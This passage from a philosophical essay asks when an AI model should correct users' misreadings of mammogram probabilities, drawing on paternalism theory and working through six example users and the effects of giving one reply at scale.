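1. The error bears on a decision.
2. The model is confident of the reference class.
3. The person has not declined the information.
4. The wording addresses the number and not the person's competence.

The condition about decisions keeps an assistant from interrupting people over trivial errors, much as Jackson's requirement of significance does. It also separates facts from values. Under what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls *weak paternalism*, you may interfere with a person's mistaken means but not with their ends. For example, you may restrain a man who jumps from a window because he believes he will float, but not one who jumps because he values spontaneity. The woman's 80% is a factual mistake, like the first man's belief.

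As it stands, though, this condition excludes her, because the only plan she mentioned is the follow-up appointment, and she should go to that either way. It seems absurd to leave her terrified until then just because her fear won't change what she does. So the condition should also cover distress, as long as her message gives some sign of it.

An assistant can be confident about the reference class without knowing the exact base rate, since even a rough range for routine screening rules out 80%. If it doesn't know why she had the scan, it can still meet this condition by making its correction conditional on the scan being routine.

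Declining is different from not asking, as the court in *Montgomery* recognised, and on Harter's account overriding an explicit refusal is the wrong itself.

The assistant always controls its wording, so if a draft fails the condition about wording, the assistant should rewrite it. For example, it can replace "You have confused two conditional probabilities," which grades the user's work, with "The 80% is about women who have cancer," which corrects a number.

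Stating the right figure without comment doesn't avoid the problem, because it doesn't show the user why the figure is right. Galley uses Sarah McGrath's distinction between opaque and transparent evidence to explain this. *Opaque* evidence suggests that a claim is true without showing why, as when you infer that a theorem holds because an exam asks you to prove it. *Transparent* evidence, such as the proof, also shows why. An 8% given without explanation is opaque. People often rightly accept opaque evidence from experts, and Galley sees nothing wrong with taking a botanist's word about plants. But the woman already has an 80% that she trusts, and opaque evidence gives her no way to choose between the two figures. The bare figure is also not always the more respectful option, since developers who choose it because they think the explanation would be beyond her are doing what David did.

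### Six users

A frightened woman writes that her routine mammogram was positive, that she therefore has an 80% chance of cancer, and that she has decided on a mastectomy. She asks how long recovery takes. The assistant should correct her, because 95 of 103 women with her result have no cancer. If the assistant waits for her to discover this herself, as Peter should have waited for Claire, she could lose a breast. Giving her only the correct figure isn't enough, because that doesn't address her 80%. The assistant should tell her that the 80% isn't her own chance, explain why, and point out that a biopsy comes before any decision about surgery. If she later says that she understands and would still prefer the operation because she can't live with the uncertainty, she is expressing a value, which she and her surgeon can discuss without more statistics from the assistant.

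Another user asks only what "calcification" means on her report. She has stated no probability, so there is nothing to correct, and warning her against an error she may never have made would be a clear case of the distrust Tsai describes. The assistant should explain that calcifications are small deposits of calcium and that many are harmless. If she had asked about the word "positive" instead, the answer should include the 8%, because what a positive result means includes how often it turns out to be cancer. Stating the figure without comment would be enough, because she has no other figure in mind to correct.

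A user who says she wants no statistics is the hardest to help with a bare figure, because that is what she refused. If she is only asking where to park at the clinic, the assistant should leave the subject alone. If she is about to act on the 80%, the assistant can warn her without giving odds, though even that may be more than she wanted to hear. Warning her seems less bad than letting her act on the error, though it would still be wrong on a strict reading of Harter. Some people who refuse statistics are tired of numbers and would welcome the news, and the assistant can't tell from one sentence whether she is one of them.

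Suppose a family doctor asks for help with a letter telling a patient that her positive screening result means an 80% chance of cancer. The charge of paternalism mostly doesn't apply here, because paternalism, on the standard account, means interfering with someone for their own good, and the assistant would be correcting the doctor for the patient's sake. The doctor's medical degree is no reason to hold back, since doctors do badly on this problem. The letter has room for only one number, so the assistant must explain why it hasn't used the doctor's. It can say briefly that at a base rate of 1%, the positive predictive value is about 8%. It should also ask whether the patient had symptoms, because the doctor may have felt a lump.

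Suppose a user wants help with a thank-you card for a nurse and mentions that last year her mammogram gave her "an 80% chance of cancer" before a biopsy came back clear. Correcting her would be pedantic, and mentioning the 8% figure would confuse her. Her error isn't quite harmless. At the textbook false-positive rate, a healthy woman who has ten more mammograms has about a 64% chance of at least one more false alarm, if the errors are independent, and she may be just as frightened next time. The assistant can explain the base rate then, when it would be useful to her.

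The last user is seventy-two. She has a breast lump and a negative mammogram, and she wants to cancel her breast clinic appointment because she thinks the test has ruled out cancer. She has neglected a base rate too, but her error makes her risk look lower than it is. Nearly half of women over seventy with a breast lump have cancer, or about 480 in 1,000. A mammogram with textbook accuracy would miss 96 of those 480, and about 470 of the 520 women without cancer would also test negative. So 96 of the 566 women with a negative result, or 17%, would have cancer. With the figures from the diagnostic clinic in São Paulo, where mammograms missed fewer cancers, the share would be about 4%.

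Staying silent would do this woman the most harm, even though it would feel kindest. She has given her age and her symptom, so the assistant can be fairly sure of the reference class, and she is about to act on her mistake. But giving her only the correct figure could also fail badly, because someone hoping for good news may read "between 4% and 17%" as a reason to cancel the appointment. The assistant should tell her plainly that a negative mammogram doesn't rule out cancer when there is a lump, and that she should keep the appointment. It can then give her the range if she wants it.

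### One system and millions of users

Peter speaks to one daughter, while a widely used assistant gives similar replies to a vast number of strangers, which makes its corrections less insulting. *Paternalism at a Distance* (2024) argues that paternalism carries less stigma when it comes from a state than from an individual, because general laws don't single people out. Drivers don't generally take a seat-belt law as a comment on their own driving. By the same reasoning, an assistant that gives the positive predictive value to everyone who reports a positive screening test passes no judgement on any of them. The article also warns that policy-makers may still feel superior to citizens, and developers could feel the same about users.

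Treating users selectively raises the difficulty again because, as Mitchell argues, choosing who sees which arguments can mislead people even if every argument is sound. An assistant might give a full explanation to users who write like statisticians and simply reassure everyone else that "most positive results are false alarms". Each reply would be true, but the second group would never learn that a figure existed. Adapting the length and wording to the reader seems fine, as long as everyone can get the same facts.

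Small choices of wording also matter more at scale. Suppose one in 10,000 of the 50 million health questions that Microsoft's products receive each day comes from someone at routine screening who has misread a positive result. That makes 5,000 people a day, about 4,600 of whom don't have cancer and would be relieved to hear the right figure. But if the words "only 8%" led 1% of the 5,000 to skip their follow-up, that would be 50 people a day, about 4 of whom would have cancer. A doctor who used the same phrase might never see a case go wrong. All the numbers except Microsoft's are invented, but the example shows why a developer should test the exact wording on real patients and measure whether they attend follow-up as well as what they understand.

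Gigerenzer doubts that the experts who design nudges are as benevolent as the theory requires, since many work for organisations with interests of their own. A chain of clinics that sells follow-up scans might prefer its chatbot to tell women, accurately, that their chance of cancer is now eight times higher. A correction that gives the counts is harder to slant, because women can see that 95 of the 103 don't have cancer.
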